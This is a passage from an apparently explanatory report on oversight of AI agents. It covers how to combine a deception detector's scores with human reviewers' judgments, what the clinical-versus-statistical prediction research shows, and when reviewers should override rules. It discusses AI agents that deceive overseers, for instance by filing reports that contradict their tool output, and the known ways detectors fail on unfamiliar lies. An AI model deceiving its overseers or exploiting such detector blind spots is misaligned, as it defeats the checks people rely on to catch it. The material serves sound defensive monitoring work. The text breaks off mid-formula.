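Giving a veto to the weaker reviewer, who has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, is worse than having no reviewer. With the veto, the system catches 22 deceptions and raises about 400 false alarms. Without the reviewer, a stricter detector threshold would catch 26 deceptions with the same number of false alarms. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, warns of this problem in perception research, where combining yes-or-no decisions from sources that differ in accuracy can give a lower d′ than using the better source alone.

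If either verdict is enough to flag a transcript, the company catches 86 of the 100 deceptions. But it also flags about 23,700 honest transcripts, and reviewers have to read every transcript. This rule makes sense only for small sets of high-stakes cases, such as transcripts in which an agent had access to the company's security settings.

Both rules ignore how strong the evidence is. They treat a score just above the threshold the same as an extreme one, and a reviewer's slight doubt the same as proof. If the stronger reviewer rated every transcript and the company added those ratings to the detector's scores using the best weights, it would catch 37 deceptions at 230 false alarms, compared with 29 when both verdicts must agree.

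### How an alarm should change the reviewer's own standard

So far the reviewer has applied the same standard to every transcript. But a reviewer who knows whether the alarm went off can combine it with their own judgment by requiring less evidence after an alarm and more when there was none. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse people in this position, such as pilots and power-plant operators who monitor for problems alongside automated detectors.

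The size of the shift follows from the rule for the best threshold, in which the required evidence is proportional to the odds of honesty. An alarm reduces those odds by a factor equal to its likelihood ratio, so the required evidence falls by the same factor:

evidence required after an alarm = evidence required without a detector / likelihood ratio of the alarm

At a cost ratio of 200, a reviewer needs a likelihood ratio of about 5 to investigate a random transcript, but only 5/37, or about 0.13, after an alarm. After an alarm, they should therefore investigate unless their own reading favours honesty by more than about 7 to 1. If the detector was silent, they should require 5/0.64, or about 8. Meyer and Kuchar note that the gap between the two standards depends only on the accuracy of the aid, which here is the detector. The reviewer's skill and the costs of errors move both standards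 together.

At the lower standard, the reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 would clear about 280 of the 999 false alarms and miss, on average, fewer than one of the 37 real deceptions. With an even-handed standard, the same reviewer would clear 770 false alarms but miss eight deceptions.

A reviewer who sees the score can be more precise. If it is exactly at the threshold, its likelihood ratio is only 14, and evidence of honesty of about 3 to 1 is enough to clear the transcript. Withholding the score therefore has a cost. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid who each have a d′ of 1 can reach 1.41 together if the aid passes on its full evidence, but only about 1.3 if it gives a yes or no. Their approximation for yes-or-no aids,

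combined d′ ≈ √(d₁² + d₂² − 0.3·d₁·d₂)

gives about 2.3 for the company's detector and its stronger reviewer, instead of 2.5.

People rarely adjust their standards of evidence as much as they should in response to an aid. In three experiments for *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked participants whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Participants knew that the aid they were given was right 93% of the time. It raised their average hit rate from about 82% to 90% and lowered their false alarm rate from about 14% to 9%, but they would have done better by copying all its answers. They shifted their standards in the right direction but by much less than was ideal. Showing them how strong the aid's evidence was didn't help.

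The shortfall seems to be largest when the aid could help most. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes an experiment with 127 people in which performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. These were simple perceptual tasks, and in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments the two answers were equally common, so the results may not fully apply to reading transcripts for rare deception. But they suggest that a company shouldn't expect reviewers to get the full benefit of a detector just because it has told them how accurate the detector is.

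A detector could never leave an ideal reviewer worse off, because they could ignore it. For real people, the threshold for raising an alarm matters. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) report that Sorkin and Woods showed that a person with an aid may do better than one without it only when the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments with student pilots favoured an alarm that sounded more readily, with four false alarms for every miss. However, more than half of the aircraft in their simulation were on a collision course. The company's detector raises 999 false alarms for 63 misses, about 16 to 1, and only one in a thousand of the transcripts it checks is deceptive.

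### Equal weights

People combine evidence poorly in their heads, so the company may prefer to use a formula, which needs weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are fitted to past outcomes and "improper" if they are chosen any other way, such as by setting them all equal. He finds that equal weights do surprisingly well.

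One comparison used three facts about graduate students at the University of Oregon to predict how faculty would later rate them. Predictions with equal weights correlated 0.48 with the ratings, while predictions with weights fitted on half of the students correlated 0.38 on new cases. A second comparison used 10 predictors of grades for 90 students, and the correlations were 0.60 with equal weights and 0.57 with fitted weights. A third used 11 test scores to tell psychosis from neurosis, with 861 patients to learn from. There, fitted weights did better, at 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

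With few cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance. Equal weights avoid this because they aren't fitted to the cases. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to match equal weights. Moderately wrong weights also do little harm. If two predictors are uncorrelated, a sum that gives the first double weight still correlates 0.80 with one that gives the second double weight.

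Equal weights work only if the company first puts the predictors on a common scale. Otherwise, the one with the largest numbers will dominate. A higher value on each predictor also has to support the same conclusion whatever the other values are. A deception score could fail this condition in fiction, where a high score may reflect only the story's subject. Once a reviewer has established that the user asked for a story, the formula should give the score no weight, which a simple sum cannot do.

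Equal weights are also riskier here because Dawes's examples mostly combined several predictors, whereas the company has only two. If one is much weaker than the other, equal weights give half the influence to something close to noise. The 41% rule shows when that becomes harmful.

Dawes also thought that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In a study by Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' codings did. Similarly, the company might ask reviewers whether a claim contradicts a tool's output, or whether the agent did something the user had not requested, and then combine their answers with a formula.

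### Fitting weights to labelled cases

With enough labelled transcripts, the company can fit the weights by logistic regression, the method that also trains many probes. The model is

log odds of deception = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

With equal bell curves and independent judgments, the true values of b₁ and b₂ are simply d₁ and d₂. If the judgments are correlated, the regression adjusts both weights without needing a separate estimate of r. For the company and its stronger reviewer, the formula is

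log odds = −10.0 + 2x₁ + 1.5x₂

Suppose a score is exactly at the 1% threshold (x₁ = 2.33) and the cost ratio is 200. If the reviewer finds the transcript as suspicious as a typical deceptive one (x₂ = 1.5), the odds of deception are about 1 to 23, and the company should investigate. If the reviewer finds it no more suspicious than a typical honest one (x₂ = 0), the odds are about 1 to 217, and the company can just barely justify clearing it.

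Three precautions apply to the labelled set:

- When deception is rare, the number of deceptive cases is what limits accuracy. By Dawes's rule of thumb, two predictors would need perhaps 30 to 40 confirmed deceptions, about a month's worth of the company's true alarms.
- If the company collects equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts, the weights will still be right but the constant a will be far too high. It has to subtract log 999, or about 6.9, to restore the real base rate.
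- The labels must come from something other than the judgments being weighed. If the reviewer's verdict is the label, the regression will find that the reviewer is never wrong. If the company confirms only deceptions that the detector flagged and labels everything else honest, the detector will get too much credit.

A company with fewer labels can estimate each d′ separately, using test transcripts whose answers it knows. A reviewer's d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, a 77% hit rate and a 23% false-alarm rate give a d′ of about 1.5. If the correlation is small, the d′ values can serve as weights. If the estimates are too uncertain for that, equal weights are reasonable when the reviewer is clearly more than half as good as the detector, and the detector's score alone is better when the reviewer is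 clearly less than half as good.

Fairly even weights also limit the loss in accuracy if the detector fails. Its d′ of 2 holds only for familiar kinds of deception, and on unfamiliar kinds some detectors do no better than chance. If this detector falls to chance while the stronger reviewer keeps a d′ of 1.5, weights of 2 and 1.5 give a combined d′ of 0.9, because the company is still adding a score that is now noise. Equal weights give 1.06. When the detector works as expected, equal weights lower the combined d′ by only 0.03.

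## Whether mechanical rules predict better than experts

Instead of fitting a formula, the company could show a reviewer the score and the transcript and let them decide. Researchers have compared formulas with expert judgment since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually predicted at least as well. That finding depends on certain conditions, and AI detectors meet only some of them.

### Meehl's question

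In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, the psychologist who later wrote with Rosen about base rates, asked whether experts or formulas predict more accurately from the same information about a person. The expert weighs the information in their head, and the formula combines it by a fixed rule. Each must choose between a few possible outcomes, such as whether or not a prisoner will break parole.

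Meehl separated gathering information from combining it. For example, a clerk can enter a psychiatrist's impression of a patient into a formula, and a psychiatrist can weigh a test score by intuition. Grove and Meehl (1996) insist in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the dispute is only about how to combine the information. For the company, Meehl's question is therefore whether a formula or a reviewer makes better use of the detector's score together with the facts in the transcript, not whether the detector is better than the reviewer.

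In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993), Dawes, Faust and Meehl pick out two of Meehl's conditions for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula should have exactly the same information, and the formula's success must not come from chance patterns in the cases used to fit it. Researchers usually meet the second condition by testing the formula on new cases.

One of Meehl's examples, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, is a study by Sarbin of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their grades by putting their high-school rank and an aptitude score into an equation fitted to earlier students. Counsellors had the same rank and score, plus several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For women, the two sets of predictions correlated about equally with actual grades (0.70 for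 the clerk and 0.69 for the counsellors). For men, the clerk's predictions correlated better, at 0.45 against 0.35.

The counsellors had more information than the clerk, which breaks the first condition in their favour. A study like this is still informative if the experts predict less accurately than the formula, because their extra information can't explain the formula's advantage. If they predict more accurately, we can't tell whether they combined the evidence better or just had more of it. A direct comparison of a probe with a reviewer would be even harder to interpret, because each has information the other lacks.

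### What the comparisons found

Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the formula predicted about as well as the experts or better. He was cautious about generalising, because nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training.

Grove and Meehl report a much larger meta-analysis of 136 studies, published in English since the 1920s, on predicting health or human behaviour, from medical diagnoses to business failures. The experts always had at least as much information as the formula, and in most studies they had more. To count as a win, a difference had to be about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won in 64 studies and experts in 8, and the other 64 were roughly equal. When Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000, the count was 63 for formulas, 8 for experts and 65 roughly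 equal.

Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the 8 studies that favored experts had no obvious feature in common. They think chance and the experts' extra information best explain those results. Training and experience made little or no difference to how well experts did against the formula.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In their strictest sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Of the 48 comparisons in that sample, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the practitioners, according to Recht.

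Hiring and admissions are closer to the company's problem, because an organisation there has to make the same decision about many cases. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies. These are the average correlations between predictions and outcomes:

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
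|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations well and often had more information than the formula. But the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for chance patterns in the fitted weights. The formulas were also far from accurate, since even a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in grades.

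The evidence from medicine is less one-sided. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which a hospital specialist predicted the outcomes of critically ill patients better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories, so may have noticed signs that the system lacked. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than such judgments at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. In the few direct comparisons for diagnosis, prediction rules have rarely done better than doctors. The differences probably reflect the thresholds that doctors and rules used for calling a patient ill, rather than their skill.

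### Why experts fall behind

In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors' codings of biopsies predicted survival, but their overall ratings did not. The doctors had noticed things that mattered and then failed to combine them well.

In a similar case described in Meehl's book, skilled readers of social-work files rated several factors from notes of a client's first interview. A crude index of those factors correlated 0.52 with clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. When three of the same readers predicted directly whether each client would progress, their predictions were no better than chance and didn't agree with one another.

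One cause is inconsistency, which Goldberg (1970) separated from the others in *Man Versus Model of Man*. He took 29 clinicians' ratings of whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, which they had based on personality-test profiles. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from the test scores, without using the true diagnoses. He reports that the formulas were still generally more accurate than the clinicians they copied, including on new cases. Grove and Meehl call the advantage small but robust, since it has appeared in 15 studies of various tasks.

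The formula does better because it applies the clinician's usual weights every time, while the clinician may give the same fact more weight in one case than in the next. Grove and Meehl cite evidence that even randomly chosen weights, if they have the right signs, do as well as weights copied from experts.

Suppose that inconsistency accounts for a fifth of the variation in the ratings of the company's stronger reviewer, both within honest transcripts and within deceptive ones. A formula that kept only the consistent part would raise d′ from 1.5 to 1.5/√0.8, or about 1.7. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would catch 26 deceptions instead of 20. To fit the formula, the company would need the reviewer's ratings and a list of coded facts about each transcript, but no confirmed deceptions, which are scarce. However, the formula would also reproduce any mistake that the reviewer makes consistently.

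Kuncel and colleagues report that research has found little sign that formulas lose real insight by using the same weights every time, even though experts sometimes depart from their usual weights because they have noticed something. The part of experts' judgments that a weighted sum fails to reproduce usually adds almost nothing to accuracy. In the few studies that let experts adjust a formula's answer, the experts did worse than the formula alone.

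Poor feedback makes it harder for experts to improve. Dawes and colleagues doubt that many clinical psychologists check their diagnoses against how their clients fare years later. A reviewer who clears a deceptive transcript will likewise seldom learn of the mistake. But better feedback might not be enough. In an earlier experiment by Goldberg, judges received immediate feedback over 861 trials and still did much worse than a formula that gave four variables equal weight.

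### Recht's objection

Recht argues that Meehl's terms almost guarantee that the formula will win. The argument has five premises:

- There are only a few possible outcomes.
- The evidence is in a form that a rule can read.
- Somebody has recorded how past cases turned out.
- Future cases will resemble past ones.
- The measure of success is the average score over many cases.

To see how the conclusion follows, suppose the company sorts its transcripts into groups, so that the data on every transcript in a group are identical. Group x contains nₓ of the N transcripts, and a share qₓ of them are deceptive. The company makes the same prediction, pₓ, for the whole group. It scores S(pₓ, 1) on each deceptive transcript and S(pₓ, 0) on each honest one, so

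average score = Σ (nₓ / N) × [qₓ × S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) × S(pₓ, 0)]

where the sum covers all groups. The prediction affects only the part in square brackets. Once the company has chosen how to score predictions, the best one for a group therefore depends only on qₓ, which is a statistic about past cases if the future resembles the past.

For example, suppose 60% of the transcripts in one group are deceptive and the company counts all errors equally. A rule that labels all of them deceptive is right 60% of the time. If a reviewer with no further information tries to pick out the honest ones and labels 60% of the transcripts deceptive, the reviewer is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

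Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of metric determines the best decision. It explains well why no person with the same data can beat the best possible rule. But a real rule relies on estimates of qₓ, which may be poor if there are few past cases or if the recorded data have little to do with the outcome. Recht acknowledges that people can build statistical rules badly. The derivation also doesn't show that people must do worse than the rule, because someone who judged every rate correctly would do equally well. Actual comparisons showed that experts often do worse than a crude sum of a few factors, even when the experts have more information.

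Recht objects more fundamentally to judging by averages at all. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. Grove and Meehl argue that averages should guide single decisions too. They imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette who can choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers or one with five. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, but would still be foolish to ignore the odds. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, nobody has significantly improved on his defence of applying group probabilities to individuals.

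When an overseer applies one policy to a thousand alarms a month, the natural measure is an average weighted by how serious each error is. Recht's objection is more persuasive when a single missed deception could do more damage than all the others combined. The average then depends mostly on events that may not have happened yet, and the overseer can't tell from past cases which policy would handle them better.

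### Testing the premises on AI detectors

None of the 136 studies was about AI models, so whether their result applies to detectors depends on whether the premises do.

A routine choice between clearing a transcript, reviewing it and pausing the agent has few possible outcomes. What an agent was trying to achieve is a more open question, and Recht notes that Meehl considered expert judgment indispensable for open-ended questions. It can also be unclear whether a model's false statement counts as deception, so the company would do better to predict something narrower, such as whether the agent's report contradicts the server log.

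Evidence is easier to use in a rule than it was in 1954. The detector's score is already a number, and a reviewer or a language model can code the facts in a transcript. Even vague impressions can be useful inputs. In 1941, Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and examinations, including whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Grove and Meehl report that, among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 90% and the psychiatrists for about 52%.

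The premise about recorded outcomes is the hardest to meet. College grades, arrests and deaths are recorded independently of anyone's reading of the original evidence, but a model's lie often leaves no such record. Researchers therefore construct their labels by instructing or training models to lie, or by asking a language model to judge transcripts. A rule fitted to a judge's verdicts predicts those verdicts, as Goldberg's formulas did. It may be more consistent than the judge, but it will tend to miss the same lies. The company can get outcomes of the kind Meehl had in mind only for claims it can check against an independent record.

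Future cases may not resemble past ones either. Developers replace models every few months, and a probe fitted to one model's activations generally has to be refitted for the next. Recht warns that statistical rules about people also become outdated, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years.

Grove and Meehl, who defend formulas, point out that an expert's experience goes out of date too, as it would for a reviewer who learned to spot deception in last year's models. They also argue that a clinic can borrow a formula from elsewhere unless it has a positive reason to think its own patients are very different. Overseers do have such a reason, because some detectors that catch lies a model was instructed to tell do no better than chance on lies it was trained to tell.

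Kuncel and colleagues add that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a weight changes from positive to negative, which they say nobody has observed in research on hiring. This did happen with Jayabahu's deception probe, which was trained only on conversations with allies and ranked conversations with rivals almost perfectly backwards. A formula that gave the probe's score a positive weight would have done worse with rivals than one that left the score out.

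When the change is more gradual, the company can update its weights. Dawes and colleagues describe a study by Rubin, who predicted students' grades at 82 law schools from their earlier grades and admission-test scores. Rubin moved each school's weights part of the way towards the average for all schools. The adjusted weights generally predicted new students' grades better than the school's own weights from the previous year or the average weights for all schools. The company could similarly set the weights for a new model close to the average for earlier models, then rely more on the new model's own cases as they accumulate. This would not help with a kind of deception that none of the earlier models had shown.

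### From a probe score to an actuarial rule

Grove and Meehl stress that every actuarial procedure is mechanical but not every mechanical procedure is actuarial. A probe's score is only one input. Adding a threshold makes it a mechanical rule, but if an engineer chose the threshold because 1% is customary, the rule is not actuarial, because no part of it is based on past outcomes. Some of the 136 studies tested rules just as simple, with a cut-off on a single variable, but every study compared the rule's predictions with what happened. A newly built probe has no such record.

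Suppose the company has established which of last month's 100,000 transcripts were deceptive. Software has also compared each agent's final report with the output of its tools, and found a contradiction in 60% of the deceptive transcripts and 2% of the honest ones. If contradictions and alarms are independent among deceptive transcripts and among honest ones, the company can draw up an actuarial table:

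| Evidence | Deceptive | Honest | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and contradiction | 22 | 20 | 52% |
| Alarm only | 15 | 979 | 1.5% |
| Contradiction only | 38 | 1,978 | 1.9% |
| Neither | 25 | 96,923 | 0.03% |

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, a transcript is worth reviewing when the chance of deception is above about 0.5%. The company should therefore review the first three groups, where it would find 75 deceptions in about 3,050 reviews. It would find 58 in about 3,600 reviews if it used the best threshold on the detector's score alone.

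The rule also clears 97% of transcripts without anyone reading them. Dawes introduced a similar rule for applicants to the graduate psychology programme at Oregon. He had found that a formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants the admissions committee rejected and none of those the committee accepted. To test this further, he secretly sent the committee the next year's low scorers who seemed to have some special strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. The company's rule is less safe, because a quarter of all deceptions are in the transcripts it clears.

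The table is valid only for transcripts like those it came from, with the same model or a closely related one, similar tasks, and kinds of deception that were in the sample. For such transcripts, the research on experts gives good reason to expect the rule to do at least as well as a reviewer who weighs the same facts by intuition. The company has to test the rule again for other kinds of transcripts.

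Grove and Meehl advise clinics to check a borrowed formula by tallying its hits and misses, and suggest that a few hundred cases are enough. But with one deception per 1,000 transcripts, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 would contain none. The company would have to pool confirmed cases over many months or use test transcripts with known deceptions, which may not resemble real ones. Until it has done so, it can't assume that either its rule or its reviewers are better, because neither has been tested on the new kinds of deception.

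## When an expert should override the rule

Even the strongest defenders of formulas accept that a person should sometimes overrule one. In his 1954 book, Meehl imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would disregard the equation. Psychologists now use "broken leg" for any fact that a formula omits and that plainly reverses its prediction.

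The equation omits broken legs because they are too rare to have mattered in past cases. Anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and a broken leg is nearly enough by itself to predict that the professor will stay home. The equation also omits whether the professor has seemed tired this week, but that is a matter of opinion, and it is weak evidence because many tired people still go to the cinema.

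### How often an override must be right

When a rule has only two possible verdicts, overriding it means choosing the other one. This fixes an error if the verdict was wrong and adds one if it was correct, so overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of the overturned verdicts were wrong.

Let a be the share of verdicts that the rule gets right, c the share of its errors that a reviewer objects to, and e the share of its correct verdicts that the reviewer objects to. Accuracy rises if

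(1 − a) × c > a × e

Suppose the rule is right 80% of the time and the reviewer objects to half of its errors. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the reviewer corrects 100 of the 200 wrong ones, so their overrides lower overall accuracy if they also object to more than 100 of the 800 correct ones, or 12.5%. If the rule were right 95% of the time, the same reviewer would correct only 25 of the 50 wrong ones, and the limit would fall to 25 of the 950 correct ones, or 2.6%.

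The more accurate the rule, the stronger the reviewer's grounds for overriding it must be. If the rule is right 80% of the time, those grounds must be more than 4 times as common when the rule is wrong as when it is right. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as common.

### Dismissing an alarm and raising one

Counting errors is the wrong test for the hypothetical company, because missing a dishonest transcript harms it far more than needlessly investigating an honest one.

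At a cost ratio of 200, a reviewer should dismiss an average alarm only on evidence that is at least seven times as likely if the model is honest as if it is deceptive. More extreme scores require stronger evidence. For a score four standard deviations above the honest average, the evidence must be about 80 times as likely if the model is honest.

If a missed deception does 200 times as much harm as a needless escalation, more than 99.5% of a reviewer's dismissals must be right for them to do more good than harm. A reviewer who dismisses 500 alarms and is right about 490 of them, or 98%, falls short. The ten missed deceptions do as much harm as 2,000 needless escalations, and the reviewer has prevented only 490.

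A reviewer can also override the detector by raising an alarm when it hasn't. Evidence that is about eight times more likely if the AI is being deceptive than if it isn't is enough to justify this, even though most of these alarms will be false. If a reviewer raises 200 of them and two are correct, the company is better off than if they had raised none.

Dismissing an alarm also takes stronger evidence than escalating without one, because this detector's alarm is strong evidence of deception, while its silence is only weak evidence of honesty. In the company's actuarial table, a contradiction between an agent's report and its tool output was 30 times as common in deceptive transcripts as in honest ones, so finding one justifies escalation even if the detector did not react.

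### What experts do when they are free to override

Experts who see a rule's answer generally do worse than if they had copied it. The 29 clinicians whose ratings Goldberg modelled judged 62% of 861 personality-test profiles correctly on average. The best clinician got 67% right, and a simple rule got 70% right. Judges who could use the rule still did worse than the rule alone.

Leli and Filskov found the same in 1984, when they asked clinicians to detect brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. A rule was right in about 83% of new cases. Inexperienced clinicians who saw the rule's result were right in about 68% of cases, and experienced ones in about 75%. For every 100 cases, the experienced clinicians must have overridden the rule at least eight times when it was right, plus once more for each of its errors they corrected.

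In both studies, the experts and the rule had the same test results, so the experts had no relevant facts that the rule lacked. The results are good evidence that experts shouldn't override a rule just because they interpret the same facts differently. They are weaker evidence about whether an expert who knows something the rule omits should override it.

Probation officers can investigate a person's circumstances, and many agencies let them move people to a higher or lower risk level than a scoring tool assigns. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Officers changed the risk level in 10.6% of cases, nearly always upwards. The adjusted levels predicted new arrests less well than the original ones, even though officers had to justify discretionary overrides in detail and a supervisor had to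 approve every override.

Research on other scoring tools has mostly found the same. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that officers in Ontario overrode 15.4% of scores, raising the risk level in 94.1% of those cases, and that the adjusted levels were generally less accurate predictors. Excessive caution can't be the whole explanation, because Cohen and colleagues cite a Canadian study by Guay and Parent in which most overrides lowered the risk level and accuracy still fell among the people affected. They also cite a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio in which the fall in accuracy was too small to be statistically significant.

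An officer may override a risk score for reasons other than a different estimate of risk, which weakens the findings on offenders. Nearly half of the federal overrides applied a policy on sex offenders. An agency may want to watch such people closely because another offence would be so harmful, even if it is unlikely. Closer supervision may also prevent some of the crimes the officer expected, which would make the override look mistaken. For overseers of AI models, it is better to keep the chance of deception separate from the harm it could do. For example, the company can use a higher cost ratio for all transcripts that involve access to security settings, so that reviewers don't need to exaggerate the chance of deception to get one investigated.

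### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, which gives a clear standard for judging their decisions.

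A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one without being any worse at predicting it. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

We can't measure this directly from the records. A defendant in jail has almost no opportunity for misconduct, so outcomes exist only for the people whom judges released. Some of the people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released.

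Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's near-random assignment of cases among defendants arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people. For all defendants with scores below some cutoff, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's value there estimates the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone in the group. The researchers repeated this for a range of cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

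By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of them did worse than if they had picked people at random, with a larger standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released.

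The conclusion depends on extending those lines correctly, but it held up when the researchers extended them in several other ways. The random assignment was essential. When the researchers ignored it and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The division is approximate because the estimates for individual judges are noisy. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

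Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts it included in nearly the same way. Years of experience made no detectable difference, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less willing than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

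The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Reviewers might similarly escalate harmless transcripts for a week after a colleague finds a serious deception, then return to their old habits.

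These judges closely resemble a reviewer who reads a transcript and asks no further questions. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, so they had few chances to discover a true broken leg, meaning a decisive fact the rule doesn't take into account. The study is therefore stronger evidence against overriding the rule based on the file alone than against overriding it after an investigation.

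### When adjustments improve a forecast

Business and weather forecasters adjust a computer's output every day and soon find out what happened. Their record is better than the judges' but still mixed.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies based in Britain. Staff adjusted about 75% of the statistical forecasts. At three of the companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because forecasters who might have to defend a large change to senior managers will usually make it only when they have reliable information that the software lacks, such as news of a coming promotion.

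More than a third of the upward adjustments at these companies should have been downward, which the researchers attribute to optimism about sales. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points. People's worst overrides seem to be those that favor what they want to be true. At an AI company, a reviewer with a long queue and colleagues waiting for the agent's work has reasons to want an alarm to be false, so dismissals probably need more scrutiny than escalations.

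At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments appeared to double the error, from 32% to 65%. But the staff were estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, not the most likely level of sales. Before judging its overrides, an organisation must make sure that the person and the rule are predicting the same thing.

A later analysis of about 147,000 forecasts is less encouraging. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) found that forecasters' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products, though large downward adjustments still tended to help. They found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

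Weather forecasters have done better. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) compared the center's human forecasts with the computer models its staff work from. For predicting at least an inch of rain in a day, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% better than two American models over two decades, and 5% to 15% better than the leading European model in recent years. Temperature forecasts generally improved a lot when the forecasters changed them by 8°F or more.

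Some of these corrections rely on known flaws in the models. For example, when a certain pressure pattern lies over the central United States, arctic air from Canada often moves further south than the models indicate, according to training material from UCAR, a consortium of American universities that studies the atmosphere. A forecaster who recognises the pattern has a good reason to override the models' forecast.

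But a formula can learn to correct a recurring flaw. Novak and colleagues found that the forecasters did not beat the best automated product, which combined many models and adjusted for their past errors. The forecasters did beat an uncorrected rule, but much of their advantage disappeared once the rule included similar corrections. Angelova and colleagues likewise suggest giving the bail algorithm the private information that skilled judges use.

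### Which facts could be broken legs for a detector

For an AI detector, the obvious candidate is a role-play instruction, because probes often flag fiction as deceptive.

Whether the instruction is enough to dismiss an alarm depends on how often honest role-play sets off the detector, which the company can measure. Let g be the false-alarm rate for role-play transcripts. If the base rate and the hit rate are the same there as elsewhere, the odds of deception after an alarm are

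1/999 × 0.37/g

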